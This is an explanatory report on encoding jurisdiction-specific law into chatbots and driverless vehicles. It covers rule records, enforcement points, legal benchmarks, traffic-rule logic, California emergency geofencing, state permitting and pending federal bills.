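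In an unforeseen case, the model may have to follow the stricter law at step 3, even though that denies the user something their own law allows. This is easier to justify for one conversation than as a permanent policy, so the person at step 6 should decide whether the model keeps doing it. At step 4, an agent should check the consent rules before it pays for a course, because stopping halfway could cost the user the fee.

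The approaches disagree when a government orders something that the core forbids, or bans the notice at step 5. A model that puts local law first would obey, unless its designers had excluded illegitimate laws. A model that relies on its deployer would probably obey too, since a local deployer has staff and a licence at risk. A model with a fixed core would refuse, and its developer would have to accept the penalty or leave the country. A model that declines hard cases might say only that it can't discuss the subject, which could satisfy the government but wouldn't tell the user why.

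If a government required ChatGPT to omit a fact and also banned any sign of the omission, OpenAI could not both obey the order and keep its promise to users. It could break the law, break that promise, or withdraw ChatGPT from the country.

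## Building local rules into software and vehicles, and testing them

Once a company has decided how to respond to a law, its engineers need a version of that law that software can look up. They must also decide where in the system it takes effect and how to check that it does.

### From a statute to a rule record

A statute mixes definitions, duties, exceptions and penalties, often across several sections. A lawyer and an engineer can break it into rule records, each covering one duty in one kind of situation. A record of Illinois's therapy ban for a chatbot company might look like this:

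| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Illinois |
| In force | Since August 2025, with no end date |
| Condition | The user is in Illinois and the reply would amount to therapy |
| Required behaviour | Do not provide the therapy |
| Exception | A licensed professional conducts the session |
| Source | The exact wording and section number, with the date somebody last checked them |
| Company's choice | Explain the refusal and suggest a licensed professional |

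The last row is separate because Illinois does not require that reply. If the table mixed legal requirements with the company's own choices, nobody could later tell which parts of the chatbot's behaviour the company was free to change.

The date field has to record when a law takes effect as well as when legislators passed it. A system that looked only for enacted laws would have applied Colorado's 2024 AI act, which never came into force.

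The condition is the hardest field to write. "Would amount to therapy" is a legal judgement, and software can't apply it without examples. The lawyer should supply examples of what counts as therapy, such as guiding somebody through a course of treatment for panic attacks, and of what doesn't, such as explaining what a panic attack is. Where the lawyer is unsure, the record should show that too.

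### Where the rule can act

Engineers can apply a record at five places in a chatbot or agent. The ratings below are rough and assume the company already knows the user's location.

| Place | How it works | Speed of update | Reliability | Ease of audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation | Minutes | Moderate; the model may overlook or misread an instruction | The text is easy to read, but its effect on an answer is hard to trace |
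| Retrieved legal text | Software finds relevant law and adds it to the model's input | Minutes, once the new text is in the database | Depends on finding the right passage | Good, if the log keeps the passages |
| Output filter | A separate program checks each reply before the user sees it | Minutes for a fixed phrase, days for a trained filter | High for a missing notice, lower for something as vague as therapy | Good; the log can list every block |
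| Tool permissions | Ordinary code decides which actions the model may take | Minutes to hours | High for actions; no effect on what the model writes | Very good |
| Separately trained model | Engineers train a variant on the local rules | Days to weeks | Can be good on familiar cases, but without guarantees | Poor; nobody can read the rule in the model's weights |

Kolt and colleagues suggest combining legal databases that a system can query during use with rules in the system prompt and the surrounding software. They distinguish between making compliance likely and guaranteeing it. Only ordinary code comes close to a guarantee. To comply with Colorado's new hiring rules, for example, an employer could lock the tool that sends rejections until a database shows that the applicant received the required notice, which would block the rejection even if the model failed to account for the notice.

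Most laws need to be implemented in more than one of these places. The Illinois chatbot could have an instruction in its system prompt and a filter that catches replies the model should not have written. All the parts should use the same estimate of the user's location. Otherwise the prompt might contain Kansas's rules while the filter applies Missouri's.

A separately trained model is usually the worst choice for applying one state's law, because the company has to retrain it whenever legislators amend the statute. Separate training makes more sense for skills that change slowly, such as recognising which jurisdiction a question concerns.

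### Priorities and logs

Several records may match the same request, so the software needs an order of priority. A city ordinance does not override a state law merely by being more specific, and federal law may displace both, so the software should not simply apply the most local rule. Instead, each record should list the records it overrides, with the legal reason.

Researchers on self-driving cars have worked on this problem longer than chatbot developers have. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey, describes "rulebooks", which rank rules so that a car can break a minor one when it cannot obey them all. In one rulebook, not harming pedestrians ranks above traffic law, and traffic law ranks above courtesies such as taking turns where lanes merge. The ranking is a moral and legal choice, so a company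 should not leave it to whichever engineer writes the code.

The system should then log which rule it applied. A useful entry contains the estimated state and its certainty, the records that matched and their versions, the record that prevailed, and the resulting action. The log does not need the user's street address. Manas and colleagues describe a system that also marks a violation as justified when an exception covers it, such as crossing a solid line to get around a stalled vehicle. This helps an investigator tell a deliberate exception from a fault.

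### Whether models keep jurisdictions apart

A model can read the right law and still attribute it to the wrong jurisdiction. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that measures this error, using the law of China, California and Germany. In one case, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's approval. In California the teenager may be able to cancel it, and in Germany a legal representative may have to consent before or after the purchase.

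The benchmark covers 55 legal issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. For each issue, the team wrote a rule record for each jurisdiction, containing a summary, the expected legal outcome and the supporting authorities. It then created seven sets of facts per issue, or 385 in all, and removed wording that would reveal a country. These produced 6,149 questions of three types:

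- **One place:** choose the right conclusion for a named jurisdiction.
- **Joint choice:** choose the option that gives the right conclusions for all three jurisdictions together.
- **Matching:** assign a separate conclusion to each jurisdiction from a shared list.

The wrong options imitate four kinds of error: confusing jurisdictions, swapping their rules, stretching a rule too far, and citing the wrong law. Three AI models checked each question without seeing the answer, and the question was kept only if they agreed on the conclusion and cited acceptable sources. Two legally trained reviewers then examined each remaining question.

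The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly. The last column averages the three tasks and also takes citations into account. In that column, a wrong answer scores zero, and a correct one scores the F1 of its citations, which combines the share of the model's citations that are correct with the share of expected laws that it cited. A correct answer that cites one of two expected laws and nothing else scores 67%.

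| Model | One place | Joint choice | Matching, all three right | Answer and citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 | 47.8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 38.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 | 39.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 62.7 | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.8 | 86.6 | 30.4 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 | 29.3 |
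| Qwen3.5 35B | 94.4 | 98.3 | 37.3 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.1 | 99.4 | 51.3 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 87.4 | 93.9 | 16.0 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 82.3 | 90.7 | 21.8 | 27.5 |
| GLM-4 9B | 78.8 | 85.9 | 5.2 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 84.0 | 89.4 | 17.7 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.5 | 89.2 | 12.1 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 92.5 | 94.6 | 15.5 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 77.4 | 79.0 | 10.6 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 46.2 | 70.7 | 1.2 | 12.7 |

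The joint-choice scores probably overstate the models' ability. Getting three conclusions right should be harder than getting one right, yet the smallest model scored 71% on the joint questions and 46% on the single ones. The answer options must help, perhaps because a model can reject a whole combination after spotting one wrong part. A company that tests its chatbot with multiple-choice questions could overestimate it in the same way.

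Yang and colleagues conclude from the matching task that models know the rules but confuse which jurisdiction each one belongs to. That is plausible for Llama, which was right for California 78% of the time and for China only 42%. The results for GPT-5.6 and Gemini are harder to explain. GPT-5.6 got each jurisdiction right in about half of its answers, and all three right in 43.7%. If those figures cover the same questions, it got all three wrong at least 42% of the time. Swapping two jurisdictions' rules can't explain those answers, because the third would still be right.

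The three models that checked the questions included earlier models from the same two families. Surprisingly, their successors failed more than half of the questions that passed the check, so some of the failures may come from how answers were requested in the test. Claude scored 87%, so at least one model could do the task well. All of these models now have successors.

The citation results matter more to an auditor. Even on the one-place questions, where the best models were almost always right, none scored above 68% on citations. Models may have lost some marks for citing valid laws that were not on the expected list. Still, a company should copy the source into its log from the rule record instead of relying on the model to generate it.

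The team also compared ways to improve the models. Retrieving legal text helped only a little once the score included citations, because a model still had to match each passage to the right place. Training small models on examples from the benchmark helped substantially. But the training and test questions covered the same 55 issues, so a model could have learned which statutes go with each issue, in which case it would keep citing a statute after its repeal.

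### Finding the law to put in front of the model

*Navigating Global AI Regulation* (Ford, Rane and Leavy, 2026) describes a system for retrieving AI rules from 242 documents across 68 jurisdictions. The system first identifies the jurisdictions named in a question, then retrieves text in one of three ways. If the question names a specific article, the system fetches it directly. If the question is about one jurisdiction, the system searches only that jurisdiction's documents, with EU law as the fallback for member states. If the question compares jurisdictions, the system searches all the documents, then takes the best passage from each jurisdiction in turn.

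In the first two routes, the system favours enacted law. It ranks passages by their distance from the question, with the smallest distance first. It multiplies the distance by 0.6 for enacted laws and by 0.8 for bills, and leaves policy papers unchanged. A bill can still rank above an enacted law. For example, an enacted law at a distance of 1.0 ends up at 0.60, while a bill at 0.7 ends up at 0.56. That is acceptable in a research tool, but a compliance system should exclude bills. It should also check the dates when a law is in force, which are not among the document labels that the paper lists.

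On 50 test questions, the system's answers about a single jurisdiction scored 0.92 out of 1 for relevance, and its comparisons scored 0.75. When asked to compare the AI strategies of Egypt and India, it retrieved plenty of material on Egypt but almost none on India, although it held two Indian documents. Its answer noted the missing information and scored zero for relevance. Ford and colleagues suggest running a separate search for each country, which would also suit a chatbot that has to check two states' laws.

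The scores came from an AI grader and do not measure legal accuracy. The system correctly explained the right to erasure in EU data-protection law but got only 0.5 for faithfulness to its sources, because it had retrieved fragments of the article. Compliance evaluations should reward a system for admitting a gap, which is much better than guessing.

### Traffic law in driving software

A driverless car has an advantage over a chatbot because its designers can keep it out of situations it can't handle. They do this by defining an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to drive itself. *Order to Adopt*, a regulation from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, includes limits on the environment, the time of day and the type of road in its definition of the term. The domain can also include a geofence at a state line.

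Officials can shrink the area where a self-driving car may operate. In November 2026, they ordered Waymo off California's freeways after its cars' encounters with construction zones, citing an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Under the DMV's rules, an imminent hazard means that a severe injury is substantially likely if operations continue while officials investigate. A company needs to be able to stop its cars from using a type of road across a state without rebuilding its software.

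Inside the permitted area, the car still has to obey traffic law. The traditional method is to translate each rule into temporal logic, a formal language for what must happen over time. A simplified red-light rule is:

G (red light ahead → do not cross the stop line)

G means "at every moment" and the arrow means "if, then". A program can check a planned path against this formula before the car moves. Some versions also measure the margin by which the path meets or breaks the rule. Germany requires a "sufficient" distance from the car ahead, and one rule of thumb is half the speedometer reading in metres. At 100 km/h the gap should be 50 m, so a car 43 m behind another has a margin of −7 m.

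Writing traffic rules as logical formulas makes it clear what the car is supposed to do, but experts have to write every formula, and Manas and colleagues report that most projects cover only part of a traffic code. To handle a border crossing, engineers can swap the set of rules without changing the rest of the planning software. Lawyers could write those rules in restricted English that software converts to logic. This is slower than having a language model read the statute, but much easier to check.

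#### Adapting a British car for America

*Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a logic for designers adapting a British car to the United States. Each rule has a number for its country and another for its strength: 4 for a requirement or prohibition, 3 for something desirable, 2 for a recommendation and 1 for a permission. If two rules conflict, the designer can follow the stronger one, or the target country's rule if they are equally strong.

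Britain's rule to drive on the left and America's rule to drive on the right both have strength 4, so the tie-break puts the car on the right. For turning at a red light, Britain's prohibition has strength 4 and America's permission has strength 1, so the car follows the British rule and waits. Waiting is legal in America, but it will annoy the drivers behind.

The logic lets a designer change as little as possible, fully follow the country with the highest priority, or keep every requirement from both countries that does not clash. Yu and colleagues demonstrate the system on eight pairs of rules and report no measurements. Their table treats America as one place, with notes about "some states", so a designer would still need a separate set of rules for each state.

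#### Having a language model read the traffic code

*Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced LLaDA, an early attempt to skip the hand-written formulas. In LLaDA, GPT-4 picks keywords from a driving situation, searches the local driver's handbook for paragraphs containing them, and revises the car's plan. The test used a planner trained in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and driving data from Boston, where it keeps right. The average error in the planned path fell from 0.63 to 0.62 m, and the collision rate from 0.58% to 0.56%. These gains are tiny, and the method was too slow to control a moving car.

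In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) split four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard into 310 provisions, each describing one situation. They then labelled the provisions with tags from a tree of 227 road features, such as "T-intersection". For each tag, they trained a short string of numbers, called an anchor, that helps a small language model decide whether the tag fits a provision, without changing the model itself.

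The software retrieves a provision only if all its tags match the car's situation. A provision tagged "urban road" and "work zone" applies to a work zone on an urban road at night, but not to an urban road without a work zone. The language model then sorts the retrieved text into things the car must do and things it must not do.

The table compares this method with other uses of the same model. Recall is the share of correct tags that the method found, and precision is the share of the tags it chose that were correct. The last two columns show how closely the wording of the resulting requirements matched an answer key, on a scale from 0 to 1.

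| Method | Recall | Precision | Match for required actions | Match for forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.39 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Graph-based retrieval | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Tags with trained anchors | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Prompting alone found nearly every relevant tag, but also many irrelevant ones. For example, when a provision mentioned traffic lights, the model often tagged it with crosswalks even though it did not mention them. Fine-tuning instead missed most of the correct tags. The structured method roughly doubled the best scores for the final requirements. This is good evidence for giving a model a fixed list of conditions, as a rule record does, instead of a large amount of legal text.

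The software is not yet good enough to control a car by itself. It is scored on how well its words match an answer key, and a requirement can match most of them and still leave out a "not". Tags must also match strictly, so if the cameras miss one feature, the software never retrieves the rule that depends on it.

Jian and colleagues also added legal requirements to digital maps covering more than 1,500 km in nine robotaxi regions in the United States and China. A car can look these up before it reaches a junction, so it doesn't need to run a language model in traffic. The researchers tested the maps in simulated traffic, but their accuracy scores cover only Chinese law, so the American maps need to be checked separately.

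In a field test, the system monitored 20 automated vehicles from research institutions. The cars drove on real roads among virtual traffic, in 15 situations designed to provoke violations. More than half failed to yield properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians, and 85% crossed lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed the reported violations. The cars were not commercial robotaxis, so the rates are weak evidence about Waymo's cars, but the test shows that a monitor can detect violations without controlling the car.

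### Right turn on red at a city line

Li and colleagues point out that drivers may turn right on red in San Francisco but not in New York City, unless a sign there permits it. The rule also changes at New York City's own boundary, since the rest of the state generally allows the turn. Suppose a test car, with the licensed driver that New York requires, travels south from Yonkers into the Bronx. It needs three records:

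| Field | General rule | State exception | City exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | New York State | New York State outside New York City | New York City |
| In force | Now | Now | Now |
| Condition | Red light ahead | Red light, and the car plans to turn right | Red light, and the car plans to turn right |
| Behaviour | Do not enter the junction | May turn after a full stop, yielding to others | Do not turn |
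| Exception | A more specific record allows it | A sign forbids the turn | A sign permits the turn |
| Defeats | Nothing | General rule | State exception |
| Source | State traffic law | State traffic law | City traffic rules |

1. At a red light in Yonkers, the general rule tells the car to wait, but the state exception defeats it. The car stops, finds no sign against the turn, yields and turns. Its log names the state exception.
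2. As the car nears the boundary, its map shows that the next signal is in the city. The software loads the city record before the car arrives. It goes by the position of the signal, because a car can wait on one side of a boundary for a signal on the other.
3. At that signal the city exception defeats the state one, and the car waits for green unless a sign permits the turn.
4. If the map doesn't show which side the signal is on, the car also waits, since waiting is legal on both sides.

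Switching rules late is more serious in one direction. A car heading south that switches late makes an illegal turn, while one heading north only waits longer than necessary at a red light. The software should therefore adopt prohibitions early and permissions late. This would not work where traffic changes sides of the road, because neither side is a safe default. There, the car needs a definite switching point, or it should not cross.

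### Emergency geofencing in California

Some local rules take effect with almost no warning. Since 1 July 2026, a California law has allowed police, firefighters, dispatchers and other emergency officials to send a company a message telling its driverless cars to leave or avoid an area. That same month, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, identified a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from their makers, according to Moon (2026), in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*.

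Vehicle Code section 38751, as published on FindLaw, gives the company two minutes from receiving the message to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The deadline applies to the company's instruction, not to the cars' exit. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* wrongly reported that fleets must exit within two minutes, but Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* described the limit correctly. The difference matters to a fire crew because a car 1 km inside the area that can move at only 10 km/h needs six minutes to leave. If the company used its full two minutes, the car could still be there up to eight minutes after the message.

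The law sets no fixed time for clearing the area. In October, Moon (2026) reported in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that a separate California rule will penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes. Companies that violate a geofencing directive may have their permits restricted or temporarily suspended.

The message has to include an initial duration, which officials can extend. The April 2025 draft (California DMV, 2025) would have banned driverless cars from the area until the agency that sent the message let them return. Commenters objected that this went beyond the statute, and the department agreed (California DMV, *Final Statement of Reasons*). Under the final version, the restriction ends when the time runs out, so an official who is still fighting a fire has to remember to extend it.

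For engineers, a directive is a rule record that lasts minutes or hours. Its date field holds the time of the message and an expiry time, and the required behaviour is to leave or avoid the area. The location is harder to record because officials may give a street address or a junction instead of a map boundary. Software has to turn "Fifth and Main" into a set of closed streets, and a person should be ready to correct the result. The company also needs to check that the message is real, since a forged one could clear a neighbourhood of taxis.

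A company has up to 30 business days to set up the connection after an official gives notice that they want to use it. It must also answer emergency calls within 30 seconds, and its remote staff must be able to stop or move a car as an official directs. These staff will sometimes need to override the software, for instance if a police officer at the scene wants a car to stay where it is despite a directive for the whole fleet to leave.

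### Testing the rules

The most useful test for a local rule is a pair of cases that differ in one fact. If only the state changes, the answer should change exactly as the rule records do, and stay the same where the records are the same. A chatbot company can run each pair in several languages, since models tend to use the language of a question as a clue to the country.

Tests near a boundary should cover whole trips as well as fixed points. The Kansas City taxi could enter Kansas even if trips ending there are blocked, because the quickest route between two Missouri addresses may run through Kansas, and so may a detour around a closed street. Testers should also combine restrictions. In California, for example, they could order a car to leave an emergency area whose nearest exit is a freeway the car is not allowed to use.

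The equivalent for a chatbot is a user who starts a conversation in Missouri and later mentions arriving in Kansas. The chatbot should apply Kansas's rules to what happens next, without assuming that they also govern what happened before.

When a law changes, testers can set the system's clock to just before and just after the new rule takes effect. Colorado's new act starts at midnight on 1 January 2027, when it will be 2 a.m. in Virginia, so a server there that used its own local time would switch two hours early. If the software assesses a job applicant in December and the employer rejects them in January, a lawyer has to decide which rules apply before engineers can write the test. Testers should also check that the system no longer applies repealed rules.

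To test how a system handles uncertain location, engineers can feed it wrong, missing and contradictory signals. A chatbot that receives a Kansas internet address and a Missouri billing address should ask which state matters, or give an answer that works in both. Engineers can test a car by adding errors to its measured position. If these errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 m, a car that measures itself as 6 m from the border has about a 0.1% chance of being over it at any one moment. But 6 m is wider than a traffic lane, and State Line Road runs along the border, so the Kansas City company would do better to keep its empty taxis off that road until the 12 months are up.

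The failures that these tests find tend to be of a few kinds:

| Failure | Example | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed rule | A car does not register a sign, so it never retrieves the rule about it | Remove one feature at a time from a scene |
| Rule applied too widely | An Illinois chatbot refuses to explain what a panic attack is | Use cases just outside the rule's condition |
| Swapped jurisdictions | A chatbot gives California's contract rule as Germany's | Keep the facts and change the place |
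| Outdated or premature law | A hiring tool follows an act that never took effect | Change the clock |
| Leak into other places | People in Indiana get the Illinois version | Compare replies with the standard version |
| Disagreement between parts | The prompt is set to Kansas and the filter to Missouri | Compare the locations in the log |

A company can't test every combination of place, date and situation, and testing costs more with each local version. It should start where a mistake would cause the most harm and repeat those tests after every model update, since a new model may follow the same instruction differently. Simulations also miss some failures. Waymo's cars kept illegally passing stopped school buses in Austin after a software fix, so even after a car passes its tests, a company should keep a monitor running on the road, like the one in the Chinese field test.

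## Getting permission to run driverless vehicles state by state

A driverless taxi that passes its company's tests may still need government permission to carry passengers. In Arizona, the company gets permission mainly by filing paperwork, while in California it has to satisfy two agencies.

### Why driving software falls between federal and state law

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes standards for vehicle parts such as brakes, lights and mirrors. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet these standards and do not need NHTSA's approval before selling a new model, but NHTSA can later investigate defects and order recalls. States license drivers, register vehicles, enforce traffic law and set rules on insurance and liability. The U.S. Department of Transportation confirmed in 2016 that this division of responsibilities also applied to highly automated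 vehicles.

The federal government regulates vehicles and states license drivers, but driving software does not fit neatly into either category. No federal standard yet covers how well it drives, so states have been able to judge its competence, much as they do with a person taking a driving test.

The same mistake can concern both state and federal governments. If a driverless car runs a red light in Phoenix, it breaks Arizona's traffic law. If the software would do the same anywhere, the fault may also be a safety defect, and NHTSA could seek a nationwide recall.

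States can also overstep into matters that the federal government regulates. California requires driverless cars to have a two-way voice link for emergency crews and a visible sign that the driving system is on. The law firm Covington warns in *California’s new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) that federal law might override such design requirements.

### California's two agencies

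California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the vehicle may drive itself on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers for hire. The DMV adopted revised regulations on 28 April 2026, which left the commission's requirements unchanged. An ordinary robotaxi now goes through these steps:

1. The company gets a permit to test with a driver aboard. It shows that it can pay damages after a crash, then drives at least 50,000 miles.
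2. It gets a second permit and drives another 50,000 miles without a driver.
3. It applies to the DMV for a deployment permit. The department gives public notice and has to find that the car poses no "unreasonable risk" of a crash or injury.
4. It obtains a passenger-carrier permit and a driverless deployment permit from the utilities commission, which also requires a passenger safety plan and regular data on trips.

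Twenty cars that each drive 100 miles a day would finish one 50,000-mile phase in 25 days. For a well-funded company, the harder requirement is probably the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. California requires it to cover at least 14 subjects. DMV staff evaluate it and may bring in outside experts. NHTSA has for years invited companies to publish voluntary safety assessments, but it does not approve or comment on them.

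The regulations do not define "unreasonable risk", so the DMV has a lot of discretion and applicants can't be sure what will satisfy it. A permit also covers only the service described in the application. According to Covington, seven kinds of change require a modified permit, including a change in the days of operation. A company that wants to extend a weekday service to Sundays may therefore have to supply more test miles and documents.

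#### What the company reports

California used to collect reports of disengagements, the occasions when a test car's automated mode switched off or a driver took over. The new rules replace them with four other measures, described in the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026):

- **Immobilisations.** The company reports each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a human to drive it, either on the spot or remotely. The report gives the length of the stop and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle.
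- **Hard braking.** During testing, the company reports when a car on a road with a limit of at least 35 mph brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s. Braking at 6 m/s² for half a second would just qualify.
- **System failures.** These are faults that stop the software from driving reliably.
- **Miles travelled.** Officials need these to turn a count of incidents into a rate.

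Since April, companies with deployment permits have had to send crash reports to the DMV. The state previously required these reports only from companies that were testing, although federal rules already covered both.

#### What happens when a car breaks the rules

The DMV can now restrict a fleet without shutting it down. It can reduce the number of cars, limit when, where and in what weather they drive, or require a person aboard. Under the 2018 rules, its only formal powers were to suspend or revoke a permit, so when it wanted the robotaxi company Cruise to halve its fleet in 2023, it had to get Cruise to agree. The November 2026 order that took Waymo off California's freeways left the rest of the company's service running. To have a restriction lifted, a company submits data showing how it has dealt with the problem.

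Since 1 July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as dangerous driving. The Assembly paper points out that police need not send the DMV a copy, so the DMV depends on the company to report its own offence. The rules also set no penalty.

In ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman argues that a fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to a large company. He thinks what happens after the notice matters more. The DMV could treat repeated notices as grounds for a restriction, but the Assembly paper found it unclear whether the agency would act on them at all.

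#### Driverless trucks

Until April 2026, California barred automated vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds when fully loaded. Many Californian developers tested their large trucks in Texas and other states instead, according to the trade site Carrier Atlas.

A developer can now deploy a heavy truck in California after 500,000 test miles with a driver and another 500,000 without one. At least 100,000 miles in each phase must be driven in California, so developers who left the state can count much of their driving elsewhere toward the total. Driverless trucks still may not carry hazardous materials, bulk liquids, oversized loads or household goods for people who are moving. They must also stay off local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, unless the road is on a direct route between places such as depots, warehouses and charging stations.

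### Texas, Arizona and New York

For years, Texas let companies run driverless vehicles without applying to a state agency, as long as the vehicles met conditions in its transport code. Under Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, companies have needed state authorisation since 2026 to carry people or goods commercially without a human driver. Applicants attest that their vehicles can obey traffic law, record driving data, and stop safely if the system fails. They also give the state police a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the vehicles. Texas sets no minimum mileage, and its DMV does not have to evaluate a safety case.

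In Arizona a company certifies much the same things to the state's Department of Transportation and files a plan for the police. To charge fares through an app, it also needs the kind of permit that Uber and Lyft hold. The statute mainly requires filings, and officials can order a company to stop operating if it has not filed. They have used broader powers in an emergency, as when the governor suspended Uber's tests after a fatal crash in 2018.

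New York approves only tests with a licensed driver aboard, so a company cannot get a commercial permit there no matter how many miles it drives. New York City requires its own permit on top of the state's. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing a limited commercial service outside the city, but she withdrew the plan the next month.

| State | Before a driverless commercial service | Reports to the state | Who can stop it, and why | Driverless trucks |
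|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Test miles, a safety case and permits from two agencies | Crashes, immobilisations, system failures, miles and passenger trips | DMV, for unreasonable risk or an imminent hazard; the utilities commission can stop paid rides | Eligible since April 2026, after 1 million test miles |
| Texas | State DMV authorisation, based largely on the company's own statements | No routine safety reports like California's | State DMV, if operation has caused or is likely to cause serious bodily injury | Same authorisation as taxis |
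| Arizona | Certification and a police plan; a ride-hailing permit for fares | No routine safety reports like California's | Department of Transportation, mainly for missing filings | Same certification as taxis |
| New York | Not available | Details of approved tests | State DMV, for breaking the conditions of the test | Not allowed without a driver |

Companies in all four states also have to report crashes to NHTSA, so Texas and Arizona have some information. But the federal reports would not show how often a car blocked a fire engine without hitting anything.

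### The same car in two states

In 2025, Tesla offered rides in the same model of car in Texas and California, with a company employee in each car. The employee sat in the front passenger seat in Austin but had to sit behind the wheel in the San Francisco area, because Tesla's only testing permit from California's DMV required a driver.

Waymo's freeway pause in November 2026 shows how California and Arizona differ when something goes wrong. The company stopped using freeways in San Francisco and Phoenix, but only California had ordered it to. Waymo can restart in Phoenix when it decides its software is ready, unless a regulator steps in, but in California it has to persuade the DMV first. Even if one software update fixed the cars in both cities on the same night, the San Francisco cars could stay off freeways for weeks afterward.

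California's system gives the public an independent check on whether the fix works. Arizona's has no such check, so a good fix can reach passengers sooner, but the public relies on the company to recognise a bad one.

### The Zoox exemption

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, builds a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. Several federal standards are written for human drivers, who need controls, mirrors and a clear windscreen. A manufacturer that cannot certify that its vehicle complies needs an exemption from NHTSA before it can use the vehicle commercially.

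NHTSA gave Zoox an exemption for demonstrations in 2025 and another for commercial service in 2026. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the 2026 exemption was the first NHTSA had granted for the commercial deployment of purpose-built robotaxis without manual controls. The federal limit on the number of exempted vehicles still keeps the fleet small.

The exemption covers only the vehicle. Zoox still needs permission from California's DMV and utilities commission to charge passengers there. The exemption doesn't help in New York, because the state requires a licensed driver aboard and the vehicle has no steering controls for that driver to use.

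### Two bills in Congress

Two committees of the House of Representatives share responsibility for driverless vehicles. Energy and Commerce handles vehicle safety, and Transportation and Infrastructure handles the operation of commercial trucks and buses. Each has produced a bill, but neither would completely replace the state systems.

#### The SELF DRIVE Act

The SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390) would cover passenger vehicles. It would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case for their driving systems and raise the annual limit on exempted vehicles from 2,500 to 90,000 per manufacturer. The higher limit would let Zoox serve much of the country rather than a few cities.

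The bill would also bar states from keeping their own rules on the design, construction or performance of driving systems, but let them keep regulating traditional subjects such as registration, insurance and traffic law. It is unclear what "performance" covers. California's deployment permit depends on how well the software drives, which sounds like performance, but a driving test also measures performance, and nobody thinks federal law stops states from testing drivers. If Congress passes the bill without settling this, a court will probably have to decide how much of its permit system California can keep.

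A subcommittee approved the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that the parties on the full Energy and Commerce Committee had still not reached agreement in June. The committee had approved a separate motor-vehicle bill without any major provisions on automated driving. If Congress does not enact the SELF DRIVE Act before the new Congress begins in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

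#### The BUILD America 250 Act

The BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870) is a five-year, $580 billion transport bill. Its part on automated commercial vehicles covers heavy trucks and large passenger vehicles, but not most robotaxis. It would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard requiring manufacturers to argue that a truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver.

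The manufacturer would certify its own compliance, unlike in California. *The BUILD America 250 Act*, by the law firm Sidley, says it is unclear how regulators would judge whether a safety case was good enough. A company could write a long, well-organised argument around weak evidence, and under self-certification its trucks might be on the road before an official noticed.

The bill would require a human aboard school buses and vehicles carrying hazardous materials. Sidley questions this because a truck that met the standard would by definition be at least as safe without a driver. The usual answer would be that a crash involving children or chemicals is so serious that lawmakers want a person there to help afterwards, whatever the software can do.

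The bill would require remote staff to work in the United States. California does not require this, and its DMV told the Assembly that a foreign driving licence is valid for the job. A company that runs Californian trucks from an overseas control room would have to move its staff there to the United States.

The bill would preempt state law only narrowly. Federal law already lets the Department of Transportation override state commercial-vehicle safety rules that are stricter than federal ones, and the bill would confirm that this power covers automated trucks. The department would have to find that the state rule has no safety benefit, is incompatible with the federal rule, or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce.

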